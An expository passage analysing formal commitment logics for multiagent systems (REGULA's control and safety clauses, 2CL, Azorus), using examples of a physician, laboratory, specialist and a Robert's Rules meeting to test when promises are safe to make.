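| The patient signs up | trouble | test · evaluate | Conditional |
| She shows signs of heart trouble | ⊤ | test · evaluate | Detached |
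| The laboratory runs the test | ⊤ | evaluate | Detached |
| The specialist evaluates the results | ⊤ | ⊤ | Discharged |

The outcome changes if these events happen in a different order. If the heart trouble appears before she signs up, the antecedent becomes 0 and the commitment expires, so the physician has promised nothing about existing conditions. If she falls ill after signing up and the specialist gives an opinion before the test, the physician immediately violates the commitment, however good the opinion is.

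The formula also leaves out the physician's promise to refer her immediately, because REGULA has no way to measure time. As with EBook's delivery, the parties need to set a deadline and count its passing as an event that rules out the test. The formula also doesn't require the test to come after the heart trouble. If a routine test in the spring counts as "test" and she falls ill in the autumn, the specialist can discharge the commitment by evaluating the spring results. The parties would have to specify that only a test ordered because of the heart trouble counts.

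### Ordering rules inside or beside commitments

A designer can also keep the commitments simple and state the ordering rules separately. Four of REGULA's six designers worked on this alternative in the same period. *Constitutive and Regulative Specifications of Commitment Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2011) presents 2CL, a language for constraining how the shared record of facts and commitments may develop.

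The main example is a procedure for contracting out work. An initiator calls for proposals, a participant makes a proposal or refuses, and the initiator accepts or rejects it. One set of rules defines what each message means, and another sets the order. In the standard version, the participant must answer every call and may not make a proposal without one. By changing a single operator, the designer can let participants ignore calls, or let them make unsolicited proposals, without changing what the messages mean.

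Rules of this kind are also easier to reuse because they order the effects of actions. The constraint "paid before sent" applies whether a customer pays by card or in cash. REGULA orders the events themselves, so if a regulation covers only card payments, someone has to rewrite it before a customer can pay in cash.

A 2CL constraint has no debtor, so it does not settle whether the physician or the surgeon is responsible for an operation without a referral. Baldoni and colleagues say that agents can read the rules before they join and accept them by joining, so both doctors agreed to the rule. But their agreement does not divide the work between them, as a commitment would.

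Neither approach requires regimentation. Baldoni and colleagues leave it to the designer whether to disable the action of sending goods until the payment arrives.

Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio argue in *On Temporal Regulations and Commitment Protocols* that commitments cannot express general norms, such as the norm that members must get the floor before they speak but don't have to speak. This seems too strong, because a member could commit to the chair that she will either never speak or get the floor first. Her commitment would have the same form as the referral rule. The limitation is that it would bind only her, so a designer who puts the norm inside commitments needs every member to make one.

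Baldoni and colleagues also describe a regulation in a commitment as something to achieve and a constraint as something to maintain. The silent member respects the constraint throughout the meeting, but her commitment stays open until the meeting closes and she can no longer speak. Baldoni and colleagues add that violations of constraints are detected during an interaction, while violations of commitments are detected only at the end. This is true of plain commitments without deadlines, but not of REGULA, where the consequent becomes 0 as soon as a member speaks out of turn.

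Using both approaches together can produce conflicts. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio, 2011) gives an example in which passengers must punch their tickets before they travel, but one passenger has committed to travel first and punch her ticket on arrival. She cannot keep her commitment without breaking the norm. The paper proposes a unified framework but leaves open how to tell, in general, which commitments a set of norms permits. In this case, residuation reveals the conflict. In REGULA's notation, the commitment is "travel · punch" and the norm is "never travel ∨ punch · travel". If she travels first, the norm becomes 0, and if she punches first, the commitment becomes 0.

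### Programming agents to act on commitments

Azorus, the programming model by Chopra and colleagues, is for agents written in Jason, a language in which an agent has beliefs, goals and plans that events can trigger. Azorus tracks commitments by querying timestamped events instead of by residuation. Designers write the commitments in the language from *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015), which handles deadlines and commitments about other commitments.

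In the main example, a seller's offer creates a commitment to a buyer. The commitment becomes detached if the bank transfers at least the price within five seconds, and the seller discharges it by shipping the item within five seconds after that. The same offer creates a second commitment, which becomes detached if the seller violates the first. This second commitment requires a refund within two seconds.

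These time windows can also express order. As written, the seller's window has an end but no beginning, so shipping before the payment arrives also discharges the commitment. A designer could require payment first by making the window open at the moment of payment.

A separate protocol limits which messages an agent may send, based on the information it has. For instance, the seller cannot refund a payment it has not received. Shipping and refunding both set the order's status, which can be set only once, so the seller cannot do both. The agents are otherwise free, and the messages in this small purchase can be sent and received in 658 different complete sequences.

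Azorus generates the code that tracks all this, and the programmer writes the code for the agent's decisions. One plan might be to ship an in-stock item as soon as the offer becomes detached. An agent can also look ahead, for example by finding every commitment it will violate within ten seconds unless it ships.

Chopra and colleagues show why a seller needs to track both its commitments and the protocol. A seller programmed to ship after any transfer will ship even when the money arrives after the offer has expired. A seller that tracks its commitments but not the protocol may send both the goods and a refund.

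Agents can also get stuck without doing anything wrong. Suppose the buyer has committed to pay once the item ships, and the seller to ship once the buyer pays. If each waits for the other to go first, both commitments expire. Chopra and colleagues do not necessarily consider this a fault, since the agents are free to wait. They suggest that a buyer who trusts the seller, or who is spending little, may choose to pay first.

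Azorus does not check, before an offer goes out, whether the seller will be able to ship. Its agent can promise goods that it is relying on a supplier to deliver, even if the supplier has promised it nothing.

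## Control over what other agents do

A seller that depends on a supplier is better placed to make offers if the supplier has promised to deliver. The same is true of a physician whose promise to a patient depends on a laboratory and a specialist. In REGULA, this advantage is a form of control. An agent has innate control over an event if it can bring the event about by its own action, as the laboratory can with a test. It has social control over an event that another agent controls if that agent has made it a suitable commitment.

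### Seven clauses

The formal definition uses two symbols. ζ(x, e) means that agent x controls the single event e, and ξ(x, r) means that x controls the regulation r, which may combine several events. Whether an agent has control depends on what has happened so far, so the definition refers to a point i on a run τ. The cone of τ at i contains every run with the same history up to that point, or in other words every possible future. The expression τ ⊨ᵢ r means that r holds on τ from point i onwards. Marengo and colleagues number the clauses M9 to M15:

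| Clause | In symbols, at point i of run τ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| M9 | ζ(x, ⊤) | Every agent controls a condition that always holds |
| M10 | If x performs e: ζ(x, e) iff τ′ ⊨ᵢ e for some τ′ in cone(τ, i) | x controls its own event if some possible future contains it |
| M11 | If y performs e and y ≠ x: ζ(x, e) iff, for some r, ξ(x, r) and C(y, x, r, e) and ξ(y, e) | x controls y's event if y has committed it to x on a condition that x controls, and y controls the event |
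| M12 | ξ(x, r ∨ u) iff ξ(x, r) or ξ(x, u) | To control a choice, control one of the options |
| M13 | ξ(x, r ∧ u) iff ξ(x, r) and ξ(x, u) | To control a conjunction, control both parts |
| M14 | ξ(x, r · u) iff ξ(x, r) and, for every τ′ in cone(τ, i), if τ′ ⊨ᵢ r then τ′ ⊨ᵢ r · ξ(x, u) | To control a sequence, control the first part now and the second part once the first has happened |
| M15 | For any other r: ξ(x, r) iff ζ(x, r) | For ⊤ or a single event, the two symbols agree |

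M10 defines innate control and M11 defines social control, although the paper uses ζ for both.

M10 is easy to satisfy. Events in REGULA have no preconditions, so until an event or its complement has occurred, some future contains the event. Suppose the laboratory's machine is broken and only an outside technician can repair it. The laboratory still has innate control over the test, because the technician turns up in some futures. To represent this dependence, a designer would have to make the repair an event and ask whether the laboratory controls "repair · test". It has that control only if the technician has made a commitment to the laboratory.

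M11 is easiest to see with a commitment that has a condition. Suppose the laboratory has committed to test any patient the physician refers:

C(laboratory, physician, refer, test)

The laboratory has committed to the physician to run the test if he sends a referral. He can send the referral and the laboratory can run the test, so he has social control over the test, which he exercises by sending the referral. If the laboratory instead required an insurer's approval, he would need control over that approval, perhaps through the insurer's commitment to approve any claim he files. A chain of commitments like this gives him control only if it ends in something he can do himself or a condition that already holds.

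An agent can also gain control partway through. If the laboratory has committed to run the test when the patient develops heart trouble, the physician has no control over the test while she is well, because he cannot bring about that condition. When she develops heart trouble, the condition becomes ⊤, and he gains control over the test when he needs it.

### Test, then evaluate

The physician has promised "test · evaluate". Marengo and colleagues suggest that he obtain two commitments:

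C(laboratory, physician, ⊤, test)

C(specialist, physician, ⊤, test · evaluate)

His control over the sequence then follows in three steps:

1. By M14, he must control the test now and the evaluation once the test has happened.
2. The laboratory performs the test, so M11 applies. The condition is ⊤, which he controls by M9. The laboratory has committed the test to him, and it controls the test by M10. So he controls the test.
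3. After the test, residuation reduces the specialist's commitment to C(specialist, physician, ⊤, evaluate). M11 applies again, for the same reasons, and he controls the evaluation.

A simple commitment to evaluate would be less useful, because the specialist could discharge it by giving an opinion before the test and would then owe the physician nothing when the results arrived. If the commitment includes the order, an early opinion violates it. But the specialist has then also promised that the test will happen, and will be in violation if the laboratory never runs it. The physician could avoid asking for that promise by making the test a condition as well, as in C(specialist, physician, test, test · evaluate). This has the same form as the chair's commitment to give members the floor after they ask, and leads to the same result in step 3.

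M14 should cover only futures in which the first event happens while the second is still open, and the calculation uses that reading. As printed, the clause covers every future in which the first event happens, including those in which the second came before it. Suppose a surgeon can wash her hands and then operate. In one possible future she operates first and washes afterwards. When she washes, the operation has already happened and cannot happen again, so she no longer controls it, and M14 as printed implies that she never controlled "wash · operate". By the same reasoning, nobody controls any sequence of two events that are both still to come. Marengo and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since in their examples they ask what an agent controls after the earlier steps have happened in the right order.

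The rules for "and" (M13) and "or" (M12) also have gaps. A shop can accept an order or refuse it for good, so it controls each of these events. By M13 it then also controls "accept and refuse", which cannot happen in any run. For "or", suppose a laboratory commits either to run a test or to send the sample to another laboratory. The physician should be able to count on one of the two happening. But the laboratory has not committed to either one in particular, so under M11 he controls neither, and under M12 he therefore does not control "run the test or send the sample".

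### Keeping control as events unfold

Marengo and colleagues also prove (Theorem 2) that if an agent controls a regulation now, there is at least one possible next event after which it controls what remains. Formally, if τ ⊨ᵢ ξ(x, r), then there are a run τ′ in cone(τ, i) and an event e such that e comes next on τ′ and τ′ ⊨ᵢ₊₁ ξ(x, r/e).

This guarantee is weak because the next event might be a different one, and the agent may have no influence over it. If the specialist gives an opinion before the test, what remains of "test · evaluate" is 0, and the physician loses control. The theorem also does not imply progress. If the next event is a stranger buying a newspaper, the regulation is unchanged and the physician still controls it, which is enough to make the theorem true. He could keep control through an endless series of such events without the patient ever getting her test.

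Marengo and colleagues acknowledge that control lasts only if the other agents cooperate. For the physician to keep control, the laboratory must either run the test at some point or at least not cancel its commitment. A stronger theorem, that the physician can keep control whatever the laboratory does, would be false because he has no way to stop it from cancelling.

### How agents give and withdraw control

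A debtor gives its creditor social control by creating a commitment and takes that control back by cancelling the commitment. A creditor gives up control by releasing the debtor. Marengo and colleagues add that assigning or delegating a commitment also "transfer control suitably", but they do not work out the details, and under M11 the transfer can fail.

Suppose the physician goes on leave and assigns the laboratory's commitment to a colleague. If the commitment is unconditional, the colleague now controls the test. If it depends on the physician's referral, neither of them controls it, because the physician is no longer the creditor and the colleague cannot send the physician's referral. To give the colleague control, the physician must also commit to the colleague to send a referral on request.

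When the first laboratory delegates its commitment to the second, the physician keeps control only if the delegation also changes who is to run the test. REGULA treats the same action by two agents as two events, so each laboratory's test is a separate event. If the first laboratory delegates the commitment unchanged, the second owes the physician a test that the first would have to run. M11 requires the debtor to be the agent that performs the event, so the physician has control over neither test.

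The case study on Robert's Rules has the same problem. As the formula is printed, when one member delegates a vote to another, the second member owes the chair the first member's vote. When a member gives a colleague their turn to speak, the colleague becomes entitled to have the chair give the floor to the original member. These are probably shortcuts in the notation, but an agent that calculated control from them would get the wrong answer.

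### The patient's position

Under M11, an agent has control over an action that another agent performs only if the performer has made a commitment to that agent. The laboratory has committed only to the physician, so the patient has no control over the test, even after she falls ill. This is so even though the physician controls the test and has promised it to her.

A natural generalisation, which Marengo and colleagues do not propose, would let an agent have control through an intermediary. It would add this rule to the existing ones:

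ξ(x, u) if, for some y and r, ξ(x, r) and C(y, x, r, u) and ξ(y, u)

The debtor y no longer has to perform the event itself, as long as it controls the result. Once the patient is ill, the condition of the physician's commitment to her holds. He has committed to "test · evaluate" and controls it, so she controls it too. The same rule gives the physician control when the laboratory commits to him to run the test or send the sample on, since the laboratory controls that choice. It also gives the second laboratory control of the test if the first has committed to the second to run it.

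Under this generalisation, the patient's control depends on an arrangement to which she is not a party. If the physician releases the laboratory from its commitment, the patient loses control over the test, although nobody has changed any commitment to her, and she may not find out. M11 as printed is more cautious because it counts only what the performer itself owes her, so it is the better guide to whether she has any claim on the laboratory. She needs the wider rule to tell whether the physician's promise is backed by a commitment from the laboratory.

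### Promises that wait for each other

The definition applies to the buyer and seller who have each committed to act once the other does. The buyer can pay, so she controls the condition of the seller's commitment and therefore has social control over the shipment. For the same reason, the seller has social control over the payment. Either can use this control only by acting first and risking that the other will default.

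The definition breaks down when a third agent depends on both. Suppose the laboratory has committed to the physician to run the test if the specialist accepts the case, and the specialist has committed to him to accept the case if the laboratory runs the test:

C(laboratory, physician, accept, test)

C(specialist, physician, test, accept)

By M11, the physician controls the test if he controls the acceptance, and vice versa. The clauses are consistent with him controlling both events or neither, and Marengo and colleagues do not specify which to choose. It is safer to start from what agents can do themselves and what already holds, and to add only the control that the clauses then require. Logicians call the result the least fixed point. On this reading the physician controls neither event, which seems right, since he can do nothing to get either of the other agents to start.

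Some researchers treat circular promises as agreements to be resolved. *An event-based model for contracts* (Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues, 2013) adds a relation for circular dependencies to a standard model of events, then determines whether an agreement exists that respects every contract and what each participant is obliged to do. *Vicious circles in contracts and in logic* (Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a buyer who promises to pay if the seller promises to ship, and a seller who promises to ship if the buyer promises to pay. Because each party's condition is the other's promise, both can become bound before anyone has paid or shipped. If the laboratory and the specialist had made promises of this kind, the physician could count on both of them. Whether a circle is harmful therefore depends on whether the agents are waiting for each other to act or only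 to promise.

### Guaranteeing an act and binding its performer

The physician has committed to the patient, guaranteeing that the laboratory's test will happen, but only the laboratory can commit itself to running it.

The physician's guarantee to the patient and the laboratory's commitment to the physician can each exist without the other. If the physician has given a guarantee but the laboratory is not bound, the patient can complain to the physician when the test does not happen, but the physician has nobody to complain to. If the laboratory is bound to the physician but the physician has guaranteed nothing, the physician can complain to the laboratory, but the patient has no complaint against either of them. The patient is best protected when both are in place, because the physician then has a reason to pursue the laboratory and a basis for doing so.

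Agents can also bind themselves in advance. In the Robert's Rules case study, each member who enters the assembly thereby commits to the chair to vote after the chair calls for a vote. The chair does not have to approach members one by one to guarantee that everyone will vote. The call is the chair's own action, and once the chair has made it, under M11 the chair controls whether each member votes, but not how they vote.

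Timothy Norman and Chris Reed (2002) proposed a logic in which an agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010) point out in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* that, in this logic, the first agent has then also seen to the thing itself, and that the agents delegate responsibility rather than control. A physician who gets the laboratory to run a test has therefore seen to it that the test is run. This describes a success reasonably well, but it does not help the physician beforehand, when he needs to know whether the laboratory has any obligation to him.

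### Handing control over completely

Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge developed an account in which one agent really does give up control to another. In the logic of van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2005), in *On the Dynamics of Delegation, Cooperation, and Control*, a situation consists of variables that are true or false, and exactly one agent controls each variable. An agent or group can achieve a result if it can set its own variables to make the result true while everything else stays the same. It controls the result if it can make it true and can also make it false:

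controls(C, φ) = ◇C φ ∧ ◇C ¬φ

Here C is the group, φ is the result and ◇C means "C can achieve". Suppose a physician controls a variable in a hospital's computer system that records whether a test has been ordered. If he transfers control of the variable to a nurse, she can order the test or cancel the order, and he can no longer do either.

Marengo and colleagues say that their work embodies similar intuitions, but it differs considerably. In REGULA, an agent controls something if it can bring it about, even if it cannot prevent it. Every agent therefore controls ⊤, whereas in van der Hoek and Wooldridge's logic nobody controls a statement that is always true, because nobody can make it false. Social control is also shared. The physician controls the test only while the laboratory does too, and the laboratory loses only the freedom to refuse without a violation when it makes the commitment.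 The nurse's control, by contrast, does not depend on the physician.

"Delegate" also has different meanings in the two accounts. In van der Hoek and Wooldridge's logic, the agent that controls a variable hands it to another agent. In REGULA, a debtor hands a debt to another debtor, but the creditor has social control. REGULA's closest equivalent to handing over a variable is creating a commitment, though the debtor still has to perform the action.

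The logic of variables deals with groups, which REGULA does not. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge show that a group can achieve a result about the variables' values exactly when its members could give all their variables to one of them and that member could then achieve the result alone. They also define a stronger ability, where the group can guarantee the result by a choice that works no matter what everyone else does. A physician who has only the laboratory's promise lacks this ability, because the laboratory could still refuse. He would have this ability if the laboratory could hand over control of the test, as he hands over control of the order.

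The 2010 paper distinguishes first-order control, which is control over a variable's value, from second-order control, which is control over who controls the variable. In the original logic, whoever controls a variable may also give it away. Van der Hoek and colleagues observe that people often want to let someone decide on their behalf without letting that person pass the decision to somebody else, so they sketch a version that records the two kinds of control separately. In that version, the physician could let the nurse order tests but keep the right to decide who orders them. REGULA has no comparable limit on assigning or delegating commitments.

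These additions do not make the logic harder to compute with. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that checking a formula against a given situation is PSPACE-complete. This roughly means that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the check may take a very long time. The same check is also PSPACE-complete in the older logic, where control is fixed.

### Control as keeping things as they are

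Baldoni and colleagues, who make control a condition of accountability, cite REGULA's definition alongside one they call "slightly different". The second definition comes from *Other-Condemning Anger = Blaming Accountable Agents for Unattainable Desires* (Dastani, Lorini and colleagues, 2017), which is about when a software agent can be said to be angry with another. The paper defines control over a state of affairs as the ability to maintain its truth value. Whether or not the state currently holds, the agent must have an available action that leaves that truth value unchanged.

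In one example, a robot in a harbour comes to collect a container and finds that a second robot has taken it. The first robot blames the second if it believes that the second robot's action caused the problem and that the second robot had control beforehand, meaning it could have left the container alone. This test for blame is sensible because it depends on whether the agent had an alternative.

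This definition of control is a poor test of whether an agent can keep a promise. In this logic, each basic action switches a single fact between true and false. Turning on a headlamp therefore leaves every container where it is, so a robot that can turn on its own headlamp counts as controlling the position of every container, including those it could never lift. The definition also covers only the next step, and only cases where one agent acts at a time. In a real harbour, the second robot could leave the container alone but be unable to promise that it would stay there, because a third robot might take it.

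For promises to bring something about, the paper's notion of "practical possibility" is closer to what REGULA calls innate control. An agent has it if some available action would make the desired state true. A laboratory that cannot run a test can ensure that the test remains undone, so it has control under the definition based on maintaining a state, but it has no practical possibility of getting the test done. Under the maintenance definition, whether the bank teller had control over the money depends on whether the modeler counts refusing the robber as an available action.

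Some commitments require an agent to maintain a state. For example, a laboratory might commit to keep a sample cold until the specialist has examined it. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014) distinguish these maintenance commitments from commitments to achieve something. To keep its commitment, the laboratory must be able to keep the sample cold for the whole period, despite power cuts and other people's mistakes. A single harmless action is not enough, and neither is the ability to put the sample in the refrigerator once.

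### Promises that the other agent can break

It may seem wrong to call this control over other agents, because the laboratory is autonomous and can ignore the physician's referral. The physician can only make a request, whereas a driver controls a car because it turns when she turns the wheel.

Social control is conditional, since Marengo and colleagues hold that agents remain free at every moment to violate what they have accepted. The physician can get the test done provided that the laboratory keeps its commitment. The objection is correct that this is not control in the ordinary sense of the word. But if "control" required power that no other agent could frustrate, the physician would never control an independent laboratory's test, whether he had an agreement with the laboratory or had never contacted it. Social control distinguishes these two cases. It also ensures that if the physician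 does his part and the test never happens, the laboratory has violated a commitment to him.

Control under M11 is all or nothing, so it does not reflect how likely the laboratory is to carry out the test. A laboratory that loses half its samples gives him as much control as one that has never lost any. He needs separate evidence about reliability, which researchers have begun to collect for artificial agents. *Empty Commitments* (2026), for example, measures how often agents promise later actions that they cannot deliver.

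M11 also omits a difference that the physician could take into account without any statistics. Suppose the laboratory has committed to doing the test if he sends a referral. He has social control over the test both before and after he sends the referral, but beforehand the commitment is conditional, so the laboratory can cancel it without a violation. If he means to promise the test to a patient who may not need it for years, he should ask the laboratory for a commitment that is harder to cancel, such as one to give him notice before it stops accepting his referrals.

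## When a commitment is safe to make

The physician can reasonably promise his patient a test and an evaluation if he has enough control over both. Marengo and colleagues call such a commitment safe for its debtor. A commitment is safe if the debtor can keep the antecedent from ever coming true, or if, once the antecedent has come true, the debtor controls whatever is left of the consequent.

Clause M16 puts this in symbols, with σ for safety:

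τ ⊨ᵢ σ(x, C(x, y, r, u)) iff, for every τ′ in cone(τ, i), either τ′ ⊨ᵢ ξ(x, r̄) or, if r comes true on τ′ and j is the first point by which it has, τ′ ⊨ⱼ ξ(x, u/τ′[i, j])

The complement r̄ covers every way r can permanently fail. A sequence fails if one of its events never happens or if the events happen in the wrong order. The expression u/τ′[i, j] is what remains of the consequent after the events from i to j, which may already have satisfied part of it.

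EBook's offer to Alice is safe because EBook can send the novel when she pays, although it cannot stop her from paying. Suppose a publisher tells an author, "If we accept your manuscript, we will have it translated." The publisher knows no translators, but the promise is still safe because it can reject the manuscript. Once it accepts, it no longer has that option, so it should find a translator first.

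Safety helps an agent decide whether to make a commitment, but an unsafe commitment still binds its debtor. In *2CL Protocols*, Marengo (2013) holds a debtor responsible for what it has committed to even if it lacks the capabilities to do it.

Marengo and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that if a commitment is safe now, there is a possible future in which either the antecedent never comes true, or it does and the commitment is still safe after the next event. This result is weak because Alice might never pay, so the conclusion holds for EBook's offer whether or not EBook has any books. The theorem is more informative for a commitment that is already unconditional, but the next event may not be the one that keeps the commitment safe.

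A safe debtor can prevent a bad outcome, but it may still choose badly, as EBook would if it sold its last copy to someone else after Alice had paid. Marengo and colleagues claim only that a safe debtor is "not subject to the whims of another agent".

### The member who spoke out of turn

Their main example comes from Robert's Rules of Order, under which the chair should not hold a vote until everyone who wants to speak has spoken. Suppose that by opening the debate the chair makes this commitment to each member:

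C(chair, member, ⊤, (ask · give · speak · call) ∨ (decline · call))

Here "call" is the chair's call for a vote and "decline" is the complement of "ask". The chair is unconditionally committed to each member to call a vote after that member has either asked for the floor, received it and spoken, or declined to ask.

Two members ask for the floor. The chair gives it to the first, who speaks, and the second then starts talking out of turn. The chair owed the second member "give · speak · call". This becomes 0 because he spoke before she gave him the floor, so the chair has violated her commitment even though she did nothing wrong.

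In the case study, a member who asks for the floor commits to speak, but not to wait. The member who interrupted therefore discharged his commitment and violated nothing. Marengo and colleagues conclude that the chair had no right to expect him to wait, and that she should not have made her promise.

She could have seen from M16 that this commitment was unsafe. Its antecedent is ⊤, which she cannot keep from being true, so she must control the consequent from the moment she opens the debate. The consequent is a choice between two options, and to control it she must control one of them. She controls neither, because one begins with the member asking and the other with the member declining, and the member has not promised her to do either.

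The chair could try to get commitments from the members. Marengo and colleagues note that her own commitment would be safe if each member had committed to the sequence "ask · give · speak". This assumes that anyone committed to a sequence is also committed to each step in it. But every member would then have to speak, and would depend on the chair for the floor. Marengo and colleagues show the problem with a shorter sequence, in which a member commits to the chair that he will ask for the floor and she will then give it. This commitment is unsafe for him because he can neither make her give him the floor nor stop her from giving it before he asks. It becomes safe if she commits to him to follow the same sequence.

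The better remedy is to move the members' part into the antecedent:

C(chair, member, (ask · give · speak) ∨ decline, (ask · give · speak · call) ∨ (decline · call))

The chair now promises only that if a member has had his turn or declined it, a vote will follow. When that condition is met, all that remains is for her to call the vote, which she can do herself. The same interruption has a different result:

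| What the second member does | What the chair owed at first | Antecedent after the repair | Consequent after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (ask · give · speak · call) ∨ (decline · call) | (ask · give · speak) ∨ decline | (ask · give · speak · call) ∨ (decline · call) |
| Asks for the floor | give · speak · call | give · speak | give · speak · call |
| Speaks without the floor | 0: violated | 0: expired | 0 |

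The repair shifts the risk to the member. By interrupting, he loses his claim to a vote that waits for him.

It also needs a moment at which a member who does nothing counts as having declined. If it is settled only at the end of the meeting that he will not ask, he always declines after the vote, and the chair violates her commitment to him by calling the vote. An older text of Robert's Rules, *Art. VIII. Vote*, provides such a moment. The chair asks, "Are you ready for the question?", and puts the question to the vote if nobody rises after ample time. A designer could count silence after the chair's question as declining.

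Members can use the same reasoning to avoid punishment. When the chair opens the meeting, this creates a commitment to the other members to punish anyone who speaks without the floor. Each member can tell that he controls whether he is punished, because he can keep quiet until he gets the floor.

### The physician's promise, link by link

Once the physician takes patients, he cannot prevent one from signing up or developing heart trouble. He therefore needs control over "test · evaluate" when a patient falls ill. The laboratory's commitment to run the test and the specialist's commitment to "test · evaluate" give him that control, so his promise is safe if he obtains both commitments before making it.

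The laboratory and the specialist should each check their own promise in the same way. The laboratory's promise is safe because it runs the test itself. The specialist's promise is C(specialist, physician, ⊤, test · evaluate). Its antecedent already holds, so she needs control over the test now. However, the laboratory runs the test, and it has committed to the physician but not to her. Her promise is therefore unsafe, for the same reason as the chair's.

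So the physician's commitment is safe partly because the specialist has made an unsafe one. The definition of control allows this because it only requires the physician to control the evaluation once the test has happened.

The specialist's commitment is safe if it is conditional on the test, as in C(specialist, physician, test, test · evaluate). If there is no test, the physician cannot complain about the specialist, but he loses little because the laboratory is at fault.

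But he does lose something else. Because her commitment is now conditional, the specialist can withdraw without a violation at any time before the test. If she does so the day before the patient falls ill, he has a promise to keep and nobody to evaluate the results. He would do better with a third version:

C(specialist, physician, ⊤, never test ∨ test · evaluate)

This commitment is unconditional, so cancelling it is a violation. Nobody else can make her break it. If the laboratory never runs the test, she has kept the commitment, and if it does, she can evaluate the results. M16 nevertheless classes the commitment as unsafe because both options depend on the laboratory. The rule for "or" does not allow for an agent that can respond to whichever option occurs.

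| The specialist's commitment to the physician | Can she be sure of keeping it? | Can she withdraw before the test without a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| C(specialist, physician, ⊤, test · evaluate) | Only if the laboratory also commits the test to her | No |
| C(specialist, physician, test, test · evaluate) | Yes | Yes |
| C(specialist, physician, ⊤, never test ∨ test · evaluate) | Yes, although M16 classes it as unsafe | No |

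### Which futures count

M16 covers every possible future, but *Empty Commitments* uses a far weaker standard for chatbots, under which a promise counts as feasible if at least one possible execution would fulfill it. The chair's original promise would pass that test, because the members might all behave.

Taken literally, though, "every future" is too strict. In one possible future, the chair gives a member the floor but calls the vote before he speaks. When he then speaks, the antecedent of the chair's repaired commitment comes true, but its consequent is already 0. On this reading of M16, the repaired commitment is unsafe too. Marengo and colleagues call it safe, so they must mean to exclude futures in which the debtor makes its own commitment impossible to keep.

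They also leave out futures in which other agents default. They state in their introduction that safety assumes the others discharge their commitments.

Debtors can cancel commitments, but the formal model has no futures in which a supporter does so, because a commitment in the model persists until it is discharged, expires or is violated. If we add those futures, the physician's promise to a healthy patient looks unsafe, since the laboratory has years to cancel before the patient falls ill.

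Whether his promise is safe should depend on what kind of commitment the laboratory has made. If the commitment is unconditional, the assumption that others keep their commitments already rules out cancelling it. If it depends on a referral, the laboratory can still cancel under that assumption before he refers anyone, so his promise is not safe.

This suggests a plainer test than M16: could the debtor break the promise without making a mistake, even if everyone else kept their commitments? The chair could have broken her first promise this way, so it fails the test, but her repaired promise passes. The test also explains why safety matters for responsibility, because when a promise that passes is broken, either the debtor made a mistake or another agent violated a commitment. In the chair's meeting, she was in violation even though no one else had broken a promise.

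How far a debtor can rely on this depends on how often the others keep their commitments. If the laboratory and the specialist each keep 95% of theirs, and their failures are unrelated, the physician can expect to keep only about 90% of his. Planning researchers have studied commitments under uncertainty. For instance, *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) treats commitments as constraints on an agent that makes a series of decisions. It aims to minimize the agent's worst-case regret, which is the largest gap between how well the agent did and how well it could have done.

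### Knowing when to act

A debtor gains little from control if it does not know when to use it. For example, the physician has to find out that his patient is ill, and the specialist has to find out that the laboratory has run the test. M16 does not cover this need for information because everyone in the model can see every event.

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015) drop that assumption in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*. In their example, a shopkeeper promises a client that goods will arrive, and a courier delivers them. The delivery discharges the shopkeeper's commitment, but he is not there to see it. Baldoni and colleagues add a message in which the courier makes a dialectical commitment by vouching for the delivery. If the parties agree to accept such claims, the shopkeeper can treat his commitment as discharged, and the courier is liable if the report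 is false.

They also prove that parties can lose this kind of knowledge when their protocols are combined. Even if the parties to each of two protocols can check one another's compliance, they may be unable to do so in the combined protocol. A physician who links his agreement with a laboratory to his promise to a patient may therefore have to add reports that neither arrangement needed on its own.

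### Several promises at once

M16 applies to one commitment at a time, and an agent can make many commitments that are each safe but cannot all be kept. For example, an airline that sells 120 tickets for 100 seats can seat any one of the passengers, so each of its 120 commitments is safe. But if everyone turns up, it will violate at least 20 of them.

The ways M16 allows an agent to avoid a commitment can also conflict with the agent's other commitments. Once a member has asked for the floor, the chair can avoid owing him a vote after his speech only by never letting him speak, which would violate her commitment to give the floor to anyone who asks for it.

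An agent has to consider all its promises together, along with its seats, money and time, to check whether it can keep them. Later researchers have treated this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program looks for values that meet every condition at once. This check would catch the airline's overbooking, but the airline would still need M16, because it also has to know which conditions depend on somebody else.

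### Safe for the debtor, harmful to others

A safe commitment may be a commitment to do harm. Suppose a laboratory commits to giving an employer the staff's test results, without their consent, in return for a fee. The commitment is safe because the laboratory has the results and can send them, but the staff would be better off if it were unsafe. Before the physician had spoken to any laboratory, his promise was well meant but unsafe, and a patient who relied on it might have come to harm.

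In work on delegation between AI agents, "safe" often has a different meaning. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, considers a principal agent that hands subtasks to specialised sub-agents while the system is running. For each subtask, the principal chooses a sub-agent and a delegation degree between 0 and 1. At 0 the sub-agent only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. The choice is safe if it is in a set of permitted choices that the designers must supply. In a planned test on hospital records, for example, a choice is unsafe if the recommended treatment conflicts with a recorded drug allergy, or if the delegation degree is above 0.70 for a patient whose illness-severity score is above 20.

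The system learns how to weigh safety against efficiency in each situation. It must also keep the probability of an unsafe choice below a limit, such as 5%. It is meant to hand over less authority as the risk rises.

Neither this kind of safety nor the kind in M16 implies the other. An agent could stay within Sun's limits while relying on a sub-agent that has promised it nothing. It could also have a firm commitment from a sub-agent but give that sub-agent more authority than the limits allow. Sun's framework comes closer to the everyday meaning of "safe", though how close depends on the designers' list of permitted choices. It covers only the decision to delegate, not whether a sub-agent carries out a properly delegated task in a dangerous way.

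There is still little evidence for the framework. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, describes planned experiments but reports no results. It includes a theorem that putting more weight on safety never makes the resulting policy less safe, but the proof assumes almost the same thing, namely that more weight on safety never increases the expected rate of unsafe choices.

### When a supporter fails

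A debtor whose supporter defaults may have time to find another. For example, if the laboratory announces that it will not run the test, the physician can still keep his promise by sending his patient elsewhere. Under M16, this option does not count toward the physician's control, because his control depends on the commitments that already exist.

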